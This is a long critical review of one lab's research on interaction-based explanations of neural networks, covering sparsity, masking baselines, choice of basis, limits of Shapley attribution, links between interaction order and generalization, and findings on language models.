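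Allowing a small error can greatly reduce the number of interactions needed. The made-up score with 647 salient interactions can be approximated with ten, by giving each word an effect of 1.1 and every other interaction zero. The error is never more than 0.4, which is less than 4 percent of the full score, though the lab's own tolerance is a stricter 2 percent. When the full score is rescaled to 1, the ten effects have a total strength of 1, so $M$ is at most 1. With no cancellation and $\epsilon = 0.04$, the bound is at most 25. The 647 interactions came from the AND formula magnifying a slight bump in an almost straight line.

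In this version, Zhang and colleagues estimated $M$ numerically instead of deriving a general limit for it. For each setting of $n$, $C$ and $\epsilon$, they generated 10,000 random sequences of average scores that satisfy monotonicity and smoothness, computed $M$ for each one, and reported the 95th percentile. One sequence in twenty therefore had an $M$ at least that large, and real networks may not produce sequences like the random ones.

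They don't derive $\eta$ either, but they measured it and found averages of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers. It was above 0.1 for over 96.6 percent of the language-model inputs and over 86.9 percent of the images. At $\eta = 0.1$, cancellation makes the bound ten times as large. They also report that monotonicity and smoothness hold for most inputs across their models. Altogether, this is a good argument that sparsity should be common, but it doesn't prove that monotonicity and smoothness guarantee it.

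Direct counts of salient interactions are stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested four image classifiers, a network for three-dimensional shapes, and language models from three families with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model's average number of salient interactions was between 10.2 and 79.1, out of 2,048 possible effects for images and text and 1,024 for the shapes. Larger language models were about as sparse as smaller ones, so sparsity doesn't seem limited to small networks. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) reports a similar figure, typically no more than about 50 per input, across several networks and tasks.

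Zhang and colleagues got a close fit from the 100 strongest interactions, with an $R^2$ of 0.997 ± 0.002 across models, but this is an average over all masked versions of the input. With ten variables, about two thirds of those versions have four to six variables visible, and only one is the original input. A high $R^2$ therefore mostly measures how well the interactions fit heavily masked inputs.

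### Evidence from longer inputs

Ten words is a short text for a language model, and checking every combination is impossible for much longer texts. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Barbara campuses developed a way to search for important interactions among up to about 1,000 parts of an input. They describe sparse interactions as widely observed and cite the Shanghai lab's theory among their reasons for relying on sparsity.

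Kang and colleagues define interactions using a Fourier transform instead of Harsanyi dividends. The coefficient for a set of inputs compares the scores when an even number of them are visible with the scores when an odd number are. A few large coefficients can then approximate the whole table of scores. They found that most of the important sets contained fewer than five inputs, which fits the Shanghai lab's view that high-order interactions are usually weak.

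In the follow-up *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fitted decision trees to a model's outputs on randomly masked inputs and extracted the Fourier coefficients from the trees. For film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for images with captions, keeping only about 200 coefficients caused no real loss of accuracy. They also found that important interactions tend to be nested. If a set of four inputs matters, the sets of three inside it usually do too. In 20 examples from each task, more than 80 percent of these smaller sets within the strongest interactions were themselves among the strongest.

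This is useful support because it comes from a different group using a different method and much longer inputs. However, it can't confirm the lab's counts, because a function that is sparse in one description can be dense in another.

### When sparsity fails

Ren and colleagues list five situations in which AND interactions are not sparse. The simplest to work through is a parity score, which is +1 when an odd number of variables are visible and −1 when an even number are. As variables appear one at a time, the average score alternates between −1 and +1, starting at −1, so it violates monotonicity by falling at the second step.

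With two variables, each has an effect of 2, because showing it alone raises the score from −1 to +1. If these effects simply added up, showing both would raise the score to 3, but the actual score is −1, so the pair's effect is −4. Each variable added to the group doubles the size of the effect and reverses its sign. With ten variables, all 1,024 effects are nonzero, and the effect of all ten together is −1,024. The same score can be written with one Fourier term. Conversely, a pure AND of ten variables takes one Harsanyi term but all 1,024 Fourier terms. Sparsity therefore depends on both the network and the building blocks chosen to describe it.

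Tasks that need every input cause a similar problem. The paper's example is deciding whether a string of ten binary digits contains an odd number of ones, where hiding a single digit makes the answer impossible to know. Ren and colleagues trained a small network to do this and estimated $p$ at between 9.9 and 19.7, compared with about 0.9 to 1.5 for the language models. When $p$ is 10, the limited-decay assumption barely restricts the network, because it allows the score to fall to about a thousandth of its value when half the digits are hidden.

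A periodic function, such as the sine of the sum of the inputs, violates both limited order and monotonicity. High-order interactions persist, and the score can rise and fall repeatedly as more variables appear.

Large OR relationships violate the limited-order condition. For example, a network might recognize sky from any one of many blue patches, and expressing that with AND terms takes a huge number of them. Ren and colleagues suggest treating the whole relationship as a single concept and removing it before looking for other interactions. The 2026 version handles this case more directly because it allows OR interactions from the start.

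Random noise in the output also violates limited order, because it creates effects at every order. Ren and colleagues handle small amounts of noise with the adjustment they used in their experiments. An earlier algorithm by Kang and colleagues, which used Harsanyi-type interactions, failed in practice because it amplified noise, so they switched to the Fourier transform.

Ren and colleagues think sparsity comes from the task, because a network that must cope with partly hidden inputs will usually end up with sparse interactions. They regard parity as untypical of real classification. That is reasonable for photographs and ordinary prose, where a few missing pieces seldom change the answer. It is less obvious for arithmetic or code, where one symbol can change the answer. Neither of the lab's two papers tested language models on those.

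## Do interactions show what a network really uses?

A short list of interactions can nearly reproduce a network's scores on masked inputs, but those interactions might still be by-products of the formula. Li and Zhang raised this worry in 2023 and reasoned that by-products would vary across inputs and networks. They therefore tested whether the same interactions recur and whether each one shifts the score in a consistent direction.

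### Do the same interactions recur?

The tests covered networks for tabular data, images and three-dimensional shapes. An interaction can recur across inputs only if their variables correspond, so the researchers marked matching parts of the images and shapes by hand. For a network that detects eyeglasses, they divided each of 50 faces into nine parts, including the forehead, left eye and mouth.

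For each category, Li and Zhang put the interactions that were salient in the most samples into a "dictionary" and measured what share of each sample's salient interactions it contained. With the salience threshold set at 10 percent of the largest effect, dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60 to 80 percent. At the lab's usual threshold of 5 percent, similar coverage took 40 to 150 interactions.

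Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 that also included OR interactions. A dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0 percent of the salient ones in 50 faces from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and 68.7 percent in 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional shapes.

Zhang and colleagues give no chance level for these figures. Nine variables allow 1,022 AND and OR interactions, so 100 picked at random would cover about 10 percent on average. Both results are far above that, but random picks are an easy standard to beat. Only 90 of the 1,022 interactions involve just one or two parts, so a dictionary of 100 could include them all. If most salient interactions are that small, such a dictionary would score well even if different faces relied on quite different pairs. They also don't mention setting any images aside, so they probably built and scored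 the dictionary on the same samples, which would raise its coverage.

The consistency test measured how often an interaction's effect had the same sign across samples of one category. If an interaction is salient in ten pictures and raises the score in nine of them, it gets 0.9. The lowest possible result is 0.5, and the average, weighted toward common interactions, was usually above 0.8. Li and Zhang call this discrimination power, but they only compared samples within a category. An interaction that raised the eyeglasses score for every face would get a perfect result without distinguishing faces with glasses from faces without them.

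Li and Zhang trained pairs of networks on the same task, some with the same design but different random starting values, others with different designs. Between 50 and 95 percent of one network's salient interactions were also salient in the other, and the strongest interactions overlapped most. Random sets of the same size usually overlapped by less than 5 percent. For two VGG-13 image classifiers, the overlap rose from 61 to 95 percent as the salience threshold for the first network rose from 5 to 30 percent of its largest effect. The measure ignores sign, so an interaction counts as shared even if it raises one network's score and lowers the other's.

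This overlap is evidence that separately trained networks behave alike on masked inputs, but it is little evidence of how they work inside. The plain interaction formula uses only the table of scores, so two networks with the same table have the same interactions, even if they compute it very differently.

The most convincing evidence comes from networks that Li and Zhang expected to fail. They randomized some of the training labels in a dataset for locating a device from its wifi signals. The more labels they randomized, the less the network's interactions recurred and the less consistent their signs became. Adding noise to the inputs had a similar effect. They computed the interactions with the same formula throughout, so the decline must reflect what the networks had learned.

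In another test, the researchers recoloured photographs so that every bird was blue and every background red. Classifiers trained on these pictures reached 100 percent accuracy, up from about 96 percent, and interactions among several image parts made up a smaller share of the total effect. This test nearly has a known answer, because colour alone was enough to solve the task.

Few researchers outside the lab have published criticism of these papers. The lab has pointed out problems with baselines, the choice of variables and the AND-OR search, and outside critics have examined Shapley values and attribution in general. The other objections, including those above about chance levels and discrimination, follow from the published methods rather than from published criticism.

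### Masking can add patterns of its own

A poor baseline can distort every interaction effect. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, show this with a score that is a simple product. With their scaling factor set to 1, it is

$$v = (x_p - 2)(x_q - 3).$$

For the input $x_p = 3$, $x_q = 4$, the score is 1. The right baselines are 2 for $x_p$ and 3 for $x_q$, because setting either variable to its baseline makes the product zero. The table compares these baselines with a baseline of 1 for both variables.

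| Baselines | Starting value | Effect of p | Effect of q | Effect of the pair | Shapley value of p | Shapley value of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | −4 | −3 | 6 | −1 | 0 |

With the wrong baselines, one pattern splits into four, and p appears to lower the score. In general, $m$ wrong baselines can split one pattern into up to $2^m$ patterns.

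Something similar can happen with real images. Blurring a bird's forehead may leave it partly recognizable, and the method then attributes the forehead's remaining effect to the eyes and beak alone. Painting all three parts black can create a black line that the network responds to.

Ren and colleagues masked random squares in 20 handwritten digits and 20 small colour photographs. They then divided the total strength of the interactions in the masked pictures by that in the originals, after subtracting the level found in pure noise. A good baseline, meaning the value that replaces masked pixels, should give a low ratio. For the digits, setting pixels to zero gave 1.17, so the masked pictures contained more interaction strength than the originals. For the photographs, replacing pixels with their average value gave 0.80, the worst of the five methods they tried. Li and Zhang had used zero for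 digits and averages for their other images, so some of the interactions that recurred in their tests may come from marks that masking leaves in every picture.

The lab addresses this by learning the baselines. Wrong baselines tend to produce many small interactions in place of a large one, so the training penalizes low-order effects. This reduced the ratios to 0.22 and 0.12. On 100 artificial functions where the right baseline for each variable was known to be 0 or 1, the method chose correctly about 98 percent of the time.

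For real images, which offer no such check, Ren and colleagues assume that the best baseline is the one that gives the simplest explanation. This rule may be sensible, but a researcher who follows it can't then cite the explanation's simplicity as evidence that it is true.

Masked inputs may also be unlike anything the network saw in training. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues describe this distribution shift as a major concern for tests that judge explanations by altering a model's inputs. Ren and colleagues reply that an input can look unnatural to a person without being abnormal for the network, and that what matters is whether masking triggers new interactions. This is reasonable, but even if a face without a nose triggers no new interactions, the network's response to it may have little to do with how the network handles whole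 faces.

### The researcher chooses the variables

In the earlier two-word example, one word had an effect of 1, the other 0.5, and their interaction 1.5. If the researcher treats the two words as a single phrase, the same network has one effect of 3 and no interaction.

In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023) study a related problem with attribution, where the value a method gives to a group of variables can differ from the sum of the values it gives to the members. They trace this difference to interactions that contain only some of the group's variables. In a later version, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods start from a given division of the input and have no theory of how to choose a meaningful one.

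In practice, people choose the units whose interactions are measured. For language models, Zhang and colleagues selected meaningful phrases from each prompt by hand. They then suggest that interactions can roughly be read as phrases the network has learned, which is less surprising when some of the units are already phrases.

Li and Zhang checked whether sparsity depended on their hand-marked parts. They had a program divide face photographs into small regions of similar colour and used these as the variables. The interactions were still sparse, and some salient ones corresponded to half a face or to both eyes. This is good evidence that sparsity does not depend on the hand-marked parts. For recurrence, they give examples but no overlap figures, and the regions in one photograph have no exact counterparts in another because the program divides each photograph separately.

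Judging whether an interaction looks meaningful is a weaker test. For the sentence "It's just not very smart", Li and Zhang report that "not" and "smart" together lower a network's score for positive sentiment by 0.77, which makes sense. But "not" and "very" lower it by 2.56, and "just" and "very" raise it by 0.95. Li and Zhang present all three interactions as meaningful to people, but one could invent an explanation for almost any pair of words in such a short sentence.

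### The search favours short, shared lists

When the lab uses AND and OR interactions together, it searches for the combination with the smallest total effect, so it finds short lists of interactions partly because it looks for them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective encourages sparsity, but reply that the result could still have been dense. A better reply is that the plain Harsanyi formula also gives sparse results without any search, so the search may shorten the list but doesn't create the sparsity. Ren and colleagues report that fewer than 100 salient interactions from that formula are usually enough to approximate a network's scores.

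The preference for simplicity affects which interactions end up on the list. An OR rule can also be written exactly in AND terms, and nobody knows a real network's rules in advance, so simplicity is the main reason to prefer one description over another.

Chen and colleagues' joint search favours interactions that networks share. This is a sensible way to find patterns that belong to the task, but it doesn't show what a particular network uses. If one network recognizes horses by a watermark and another doesn't, the watermark interaction would count as less faithful because the networks don't share it, yet it may be the most important thing to know about the first network. Li and Zhang extracted each network's interactions separately, so their overlap figures at least avoid this bias.

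### Another basis gives another list

A basis is the set of building blocks used to describe a score. As the parity example showed, describing a score can take many AND terms but few Fourier terms, or the reverse. With three variables, parity takes seven AND interactions but only one Fourier term.

AND effects and Fourier terms both reproduce every score exactly, so the scores can't show which the network "really" uses. The lab has proved that no other set of AND effects would match all the scores, but that doesn't favour AND effects over Fourier terms. Zhang and colleagues also argue that interactions may be more fundamental than individual neurons, because interactions carry over between networks more than neurons do. But if the networks behave alike, Fourier terms would carry over too, as would any other description of their behaviour.

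Zhang and colleagues concede much of this in the same paper. They write that AND and OR interactions are one possible representation of what a network does, and that their method projects the network's actual patterns onto the space of interactions. The resulting explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function the ANN [artificial neural network] models". Li and Zhang were similarly cautious in 2023, writing that it was still hard to call interactions an essential explanation of a network.

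This position is more modest than the lab's frequent claim that networks encode symbolic concepts, and easier to defend. It treats interactions as a summary of how a network behaves on masked inputs and leaves open whether anything inside the network corresponds to them. HarsanyiNet is an exception because Chen and colleagues designed it so that each unit computes one interaction.

### Which limits on attribution carry over?

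Researchers outside the lab have criticized attribution methods on general grounds, and several have proved limits on what these methods can do. Much of this work concerns Shapley values, which compress many effects into one number per variable. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game-theoretic setup doesn't suit the purposes people use it for, and advises against Shapley-based explanations outside narrow settings.

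Interactions avoid some of these problems because they keep the effects separate. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a clinical-trial study that interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect. But suppose a variable adds 1 to the score by itself and its combination with a second variable adds −2. Its Shapley value is 1 − 1 = 0, yet masking it changes the score whether or not the second variable is present. A list of interactions would include both effects.

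Other problems carry over in part. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, an irrelevant feature can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. A feature is irrelevant if it appears in none of the minimal rules that explain the output. Consider a function of two features that gives 0 only when the first is 0 and the second is 1. Both features are 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. The first feature alone guarantees the output of 1, so the second is irrelevant. But the first has an effect of 0, the second −1 and the pair +1. The list of effects is accurate, since the −1 and +1 cancel whenever the first feature is present, but a reader who looks only for the largest effects would find the irrelevant feature in both.

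Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva note in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* that even exact Shapley values can mislead about the relative influence of features in some models.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear (roughly, when they can be predicted from one another). The proof relies on there being equally good models that use different features. Interactions are not a ranking, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but they face the same conflict between faithfulness and stability. If one network relies on the left eye and another on the right, faithful explanations of the two have to differ. So high overlap between the interactions found in different networks doesn't always mean the explanation is better.

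The main theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score on the baseline. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get alone. The Shapley-based method SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Under the theorem, when these methods are applied to flexible models such as neural networks, they can do no better than random guessing at telling how a small change in a feature affects the score, for instance whether increasing the feature would raise or lower it. Bilodeau and colleagues also found such failures in experiments on eight standard datasets.

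Suppose a picture differs from the baseline in only one pixel, whose brightness is 0.8 in the picture and 0 in the baseline. The network's score is 1 for the picture and 0 for the baseline, so a complete method gives the pixel an attribution of 1. But the score could be rising or falling with brightness at 0.8, so a user can't tell from the attribution how making the pixel slightly brighter would change the score.

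Interactions don't help with this, because the method only runs the network with the pixel at 0.8 or at 0. With more variables, two networks that agree on all $2^n$ masked versions of an input have identical interactions under the plain formula, but they can still react in opposite ways to a small change. Similarly, for text, interactions can show what happens when a word is removed, but not when it is replaced with another.

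Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. The lab's method already does this for questions about masking, which one can answer from the table of scores without calculating interactions. To learn the effect of replacing a word, one has to replace it and run the network again.

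## What does the complexity of interactions say about training and generalization?

Masked inputs might reveal whether a network has learned patterns that hold beyond its training data. Zhang's lab claims that low-order interactions, which involve few input variables, usually generalize, and that networks tend to learn high-order ones as they overfit. The intuition is that a nose and an ear together can help identify a dog in thousands of photographs, while a combination of eight particular patches may matter in only one.

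### Which interactions do two networks share?

Zhang and colleagues tested this with two VGG-16 image classifiers. They split the training pictures of Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 categories, into two halves and trained one network on each. They studied the first network and used the second for comparison, counting a salient interaction in the first as generalizable if it was also salient in the second with the same sign. Because the two networks had no training pictures in common, an interaction found in both is unlikely to be an accident of one half.

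After 256 epochs (passes through the training data), more than 70 percent of the order-one effect was generalizable, compared with 32.75 percent at order six. For positive effects the share was 42.7 percent, and for negative effects it was 31.6 percent. These are shares of the total effect, not of the number of interactions. For example, if two networks share three interactions with an effect of 2 each and differ on six with an effect of 0.5 each, 67 percent of the effect is generalizable but only a third of the interactions are.

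The decline with order fits the lab's claim, but measurement error may explain part of it. Because the plain interaction formula amplifies noise, the typical error at order six is almost six times that at order one. Two networks could therefore have the same order-six pattern and still appear to differ.

Interactions of low order are also more likely to match by chance. Ten variables form only ten sets of one but 210 sets of six. If eight of the ten single variables are salient in the comparison model and signs match half the time, 40 percent of order-one interactions would match by chance. If ten of the 210 larger sets are salient, only about 2 percent of order-six interactions would. The 32.75 percent at order six is high by comparison, which is evidence against treating complex interactions as noise. However, the figure could be inflated if the researchers used the lab's joint search,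 which rewards agreement between networks.

"Generalizable" also has a narrow meaning here. If horse pictures in both halves carry the same watermark, both networks can learn it. The watermark will then count as a generalizable interaction of order one, even though it will fail on horses photographed by someone else.

The lab had earlier compared a single network's average interactions on training examples with those on test examples, and found less overlap at high orders. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed that generalizable interactions typically weaken as order rises, while the strength of the others typically follows a spindle shape, small at low and high orders and largest at middle orders.

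To find the second shape, they disturbed trained image classifiers either by adding random noise to the parameters or by altering the picture slightly in the direction that changes the score fastest. In both cases the new interactions formed a spindle, which grew with the size of the disturbance.

Much of the spindle shape comes from the number of possible sets of each size. Ten variables form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one, so any disturbance that affects all sets about equally will produce a spindle. The experiment therefore shows what noise looks like, but it is still an assumption that the accidental features a network learns from its training data look like noise too.

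Cheng and colleagues then fitted a decaying curve and a spindle-shaped one to the interactions of real networks, using four adjustable numbers. When they added more noise, the spindle grew and the decaying part changed little, as expected. But the method only divides up the total strength at each order, and they acknowledge that it can't identify which individual interactions generalize.

### Two phases of training

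Ren and colleagues tracked interactions during training in image classifiers, small BERT language models and a network for three-dimensional shapes. Before training, when the parameters are random, middle-order interactions dominate. In the first phase of training, middle- and high-order interactions shrink almost to zero while low-order ones gain strength. In the second phase, the network learns interactions of gradually increasing order. This phase begins at about the time the gap between training and test loss (the measure of error that training reduces) starts to widen.

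Zhang and colleagues saw the same sequence in a VGG-16 trained on Tiny-ImageNet. After eight epochs, its interactions were mostly of orders one and two. They describe the later growth of more complex interactions as strongly associated with overfitting, without claiming that one causes the other.

Ren and colleagues made overfitting easier to see by giving random labels to 1 percent of the training examples in two image datasets and 5 percent in a third. A network can fit random labels only by memorizing them. The random labels might have exaggerated the second phase, but the same phases appeared in datasets with unchanged labels.

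The researchers measured relative strength, dividing the strength at each order by the average across orders, because a network's scores grow during training. A falling share for low orders in the second phase therefore doesn't mean that the network is forgetting simple patterns.

A network can keep improving while the gap between its training and test loss widens. Ren and colleagues point out that a network learns useful and overfitted features at the same time. Test loss can keep falling while training loss falls faster, so someone who stopped training at the first sign of the second phase might stop too early.

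Totals by order also hide changes in individual interactions. *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tracked these changes, using ten components of a middle layer's features as variables instead of parts of the input. Some interactions were reliable throughout training. Others appeared early and vanished, started strong and then weakened, reversed sign or kept fluctuating.

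### Deriving the two phases

Ren and colleagues also tried to explain the phases mathematically. Universal matching lets them write the network's score on each masked version of a fixed input as a sum of interaction effects. The network's behaviour on that input then becomes a linear model with one weight $w_T$ for each set $T$.

They then treat training as a regression. The target is the score $y_S$ that the fully trained network gives when only the variables in $S$ are visible. At every earlier stage, they assume that the weights are the best possible ones given some remaining noise in the network's parameters. If the noise in a single score has variance $\sigma^2$, they give each term of order $k$ the amplified variance $2^k\sigma^2$, and they assume that the noise in different terms is independent. The best weights then minimize

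$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N}\Bigl(y_S-\sum_{T\subseteq S}w_T\Bigr)^2+\sigma^2\sum_{T\subseteq N}2^{|T|}\,w_T^2 .$$

The first part measures how badly the weights reproduce the final scores. The second penalizes large effects, and the penalty doubles with each variable added to a set.

A single interaction considered in isolation shows the result. Suppose it has order $k$ and an effect of $w^*$ in the finished network. All its variables are visible in only one of every $2^k$ masked versions, so the best weight under noise is

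$$\hat w = \frac{w^*}{1+4^k\sigma^2}.$$

At a noise level of $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, an interaction of order 1 has 96 percent of its final strength, while one of order 5 has 9 percent. When $\sigma^2$ falls to 0.0001, the order-5 interaction reaches 91 percent. If noise declines during training, simple interactions will therefore appear before complex ones, as in the second phase. Ren and colleagues explain the first phase as the network removing its random initial interactions and approaching the solution for high noise.

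They present this as a proof of the two phases, but they do not prove every part of it. They prove that interactions of the same order receive equally strong weighting. They use numerical curves, not a proof, to support the claim that the balance shifts steadily towards higher orders as noise falls. They also assume that noise falls during training, and acknowledge that the exact relation between $\sigma^2$ and training time is unclear.

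To test the derivation, the researchers took the final interactions from each trained network and chose the value of $\sigma^2$ that gave the best match at each epoch. They report that the calculated curves match the measured ones well across image, text and shape networks. They used 50 test inputs per network and gave no error bars. The result is respectable because one adjustable number per epoch has to reproduce the balance among ten orders. But the curves can only be fitted after training is over, because the calculation uses the final interactions.

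Test data don't enter the derivation at all. It can explain why complex interactions arrive late, but not why they should generalize poorly.

### The interaction bottleneck

*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) appears to contradict all this. It argues that networks easily learn very simple and very complex interactions but struggle with those in between. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) extends the claim to vision transformers, language classifiers and networks for three-dimensional shapes.

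The contradiction disappears once one looks at what they mean by "order". They take two variables, $i$ and $j$, and ask how much the presence of one changes the contribution of the other when a set $S$ of other variables is visible. Let $a_{ij}$ be the score when both are visible alongside $S$, $a_i$ and $a_j$ the scores when only one of them is, and $a_0$ the score when neither is. The change is then

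$$\Delta=(a_{ij}-a_j)-(a_i-a_0).$$

They average this over all sets $S$ of size $m$ and call $m$ the order. Here, "order" means the size of the context around a pair, but elsewhere in the lab's work it means the number of variables in the interaction itself.

Suppose an input has ten words and the score is 1 when two particular words are both visible and 0 otherwise. There is one AND interaction, of order 2. On the bottleneck measure, the same pair has a strength of 1 at every order from 0 to 8, because the other eight words don't affect the score. A pattern that needs all ten words appears only at order 8. A strong "high-order" interaction in the bottleneck papers may therefore involve just two variables.

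Deng and colleagues found that average strength follows a U-shaped curve. It is high when fewer than about a tenth or more than about nine tenths of the variables are visible, and lowest near a half. They attribute this to the number of possible contexts. Eight other variables give only one context of size 0 and one of size 8, but 70 of size 4. If the training signals from different contexts point in unrelated directions and average to zero, they largely cancel at middle orders. Under that assumption, the strength of learning is proportional to

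$$\frac{n-m-1}{\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{m}}}.$$

However, the same cancellation happens in the measurement even without a network. If the scores are independent random numbers, the strength at order 4 is an average of 70 unrelated values and will typically be about 8.4 times smaller than at order 0, which produces a U-shaped curve. The U-shape alone therefore isn't evidence that networks have trouble with middle orders. One would have to show that the dip is deeper for real networks than for random scores.

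The formula also needs adjusting to match real networks. With 200 image patches, it would put the middle of the curve practically at zero. Deng and colleagues get a good match by replacing the number of variables with a much smaller value, arguing that a network's features are highly redundant.

Networks can learn from middle-sized contexts if they are trained to do so. Deng and colleagues added a training penalty based on how the score changes between a heavily masked and a lightly masked picture, which let them strengthen or weaken interactions of chosen orders. In their 2021 experiments, a VGG-16 trained to favour middle orders classified 90.29 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 90.50 percent after normal training. The accuracy of an AlexNet on Tiny-ImageNet fell more, from 56.00 to 53.88 percent.

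### Bayesian networks and adversarial attacks

A Bayesian neural network draws each parameter from a probability distribution instead of giving it one fixed value, as an ordinary network does, so its parameters are always somewhat noisy. Ren and colleagues cite an earlier proof from the lab that such networks tend to be less likely than ordinary ones to encode complex interactions. This fits their account of training, in which noise limits high-order interactions. The lab also uses this result to explain why Bayesian networks resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to cause a wrong answer.

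Deng and colleagues tested robustness by changing the orders directly during training, where order again means context size. Favouring high orders over low ones made networks easier to fool on two datasets, but by very different amounts. On a dataset for predicting income from census records, an eight-layer network under attack was right 39.33 percent of the time after normal training, 44.65 percent after training that weakened high orders, and 2.02 percent after training that favoured them. On a dataset of television commercials, the corresponding figures were 25.92, 28.86 and 20.58 percent.

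An attack transfers if a change to the input designed to fool one network also fools another. According to Ren and colleagues, the lab proved that twelve methods for making attacks transfer better all weaken interactions between parts of the added change. Because these interactions are between parts of the change, not parts of the original input, the result doesn't show whether a network relies on simple or complex patterns in the original input.

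### Does order cause poor generalization?

Most of the evidence on order and generalization is correlational. The best causal test comes from Deng and colleagues, who used training penalties to change the mix of orders and then measured the gap between training and test loss. In the table, test loss is training loss plus the gap.

| Network and data | Training | Training loss | Gap | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
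| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | high orders weakened | 0.093 | 0.384 | 0.477 |
| | normal | 0.004 | 0.580 | 0.584 |
| | low orders weakened | 0.004 | 0.761 | 0.765 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | high orders weakened | 0.226 | 1.75 | 1.98 |
| | normal | 0.006 | 2.98 | 2.99 |
| | low orders weakened | 0.011 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Weakening high orders narrowed the gap and reduced test loss, but the networks also fitted their training data much less closely, and almost anything that limits fitting can narrow the gap. Test accuracy changed little. With the same settings in 2021, AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.97 percent with high orders weakened and 88.52 percent after normal training. The lower loss therefore probably reflects less confidence in wrong answers. Because order here measures the amount of context rather than the number of interacting variables, the experiment doesn't establish that interactions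 among many variables cause overfitting.

The rule that complex interactions generalize poorly can't hold for every task. In a network that has learned the parity of ten digits, the most complex interaction would be the strongest and would generalize to every ten-digit string. Deng and colleagues found stronger high-order interactions in networks for tabular data than in image classifiers, and suggested that the tabular tasks may depend on them.

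An interaction's order also depends on which variables are chosen. In the training experiments, Ren and colleagues divided each image's feature map into 64 patches, picked ten at random from the central region and left the rest visible. If a network memorized a pattern of 30 patches and only three of them were among the ten, the pattern would look like an interaction of order three.

The networks were small by current standards, mostly image classifiers from the 2010s with a few BERT models. The lab has since studied how interactions change when developers fine-tune language models, but the figures on how well interactions of each order generalize come from one pair of VGG-16 networks.

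Neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. In 2017 Devansh Arpit and others showed that networks learn simple patterns before they memorize random labels. The two phases are consistent with this. The lab adds a definition of simplicity that applies to a single input and can be used to identify the variables involved. The lab hasn't shown that this definition predicts generalization better than other measures of complexity. A good test would be to predict, from interactions alone, which of several networks with the same training loss would do worst on new data.

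A validation set (examples held back from training) is a simpler way to tell when a network as a whole has begun to overfit, because the network runs only once on each example. The interaction method requires 1,024 runs per example, and Ren and colleagues report that this takes 35 to 40 seconds, or about half an hour for 50 examples at each point in training. The method could be more useful for individual training examples, since a rise in high-order interactions might show that the network is memorizing a particular picture. Ren and colleagues suggest removing such examples or stopping training on them early, but they didn't test whether either step improves a model.

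## What have interactions revealed about language models?

To explain a language model, researchers pick a token that the model might write next and split the token's log odds into the effects of words in the prompt. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) gives the example of a physics prompt that leads to the token "acceleration". The words "laws", "of" and "motion" form an AND interaction with an effect of 0.41. This multiplies the token's odds by about 1.5, which would raise a probability of 0.50 to about 0.60.

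The lab calls such interactions phrase patterns, but the words don't have to be adjacent or make sense as a phrase. Lou and colleagues found that "strong" and "spatial" together raised the score for "variation" by 0.87. In another prompt, an OR interaction between "fly" and "airspace" lowered the score for "rules" by 0.53, although one might expect words about aviation to make "rules" more likely. The method measures the size and direction of an effect but does not explain why it occurs.

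### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In 2024 Lu Chen and others in Zhang's lab asked whether legal language models reach correct judgments by relying on the right words. They sorted the phrases in each case into relevant, irrelevant and forbidden. Forbidden phrases are those that would mislead the judgment. For example, in a case with two defendants, a description of what one did shouldn't decide the charge against the other. They checked which kinds of phrase appeared in the model's interactions. Even when the judgment looked correct, a significant portion of the interactions behind it involved irrelevant or forbidden phrases. The lab later published the work as *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (2026).

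This is probably the lab's most relevant result for safety, because a test that only checks whether the answers are correct would miss the problem. The result depends on people's views of which phrases should matter. Masking could also create some of the apparent faults, since removing an irrelevant phrase can leave a sentence that reads oddly. Researchers could confirm a suspected fault without interactions by rewriting what the second defendant did and seeing whether the charge against the first changes. Interactions would then be useful for suggesting what to rewrite.

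Another 2024 paper from the lab, *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*, by Siyu Lou and others, tried to separate a model's memorization from its reasoning about the prompt. Roughly, memorization effects are those that words have without the surrounding context, and in-context reasoning effects are the changes that context makes to them. For example, if two words have an effect of 1.0 by themselves and context raises it to 1.6, the additional 0.6 counts as reasoning that enhances a remembered pattern. Context can also eliminate a pattern or reverse the sign of its effect.

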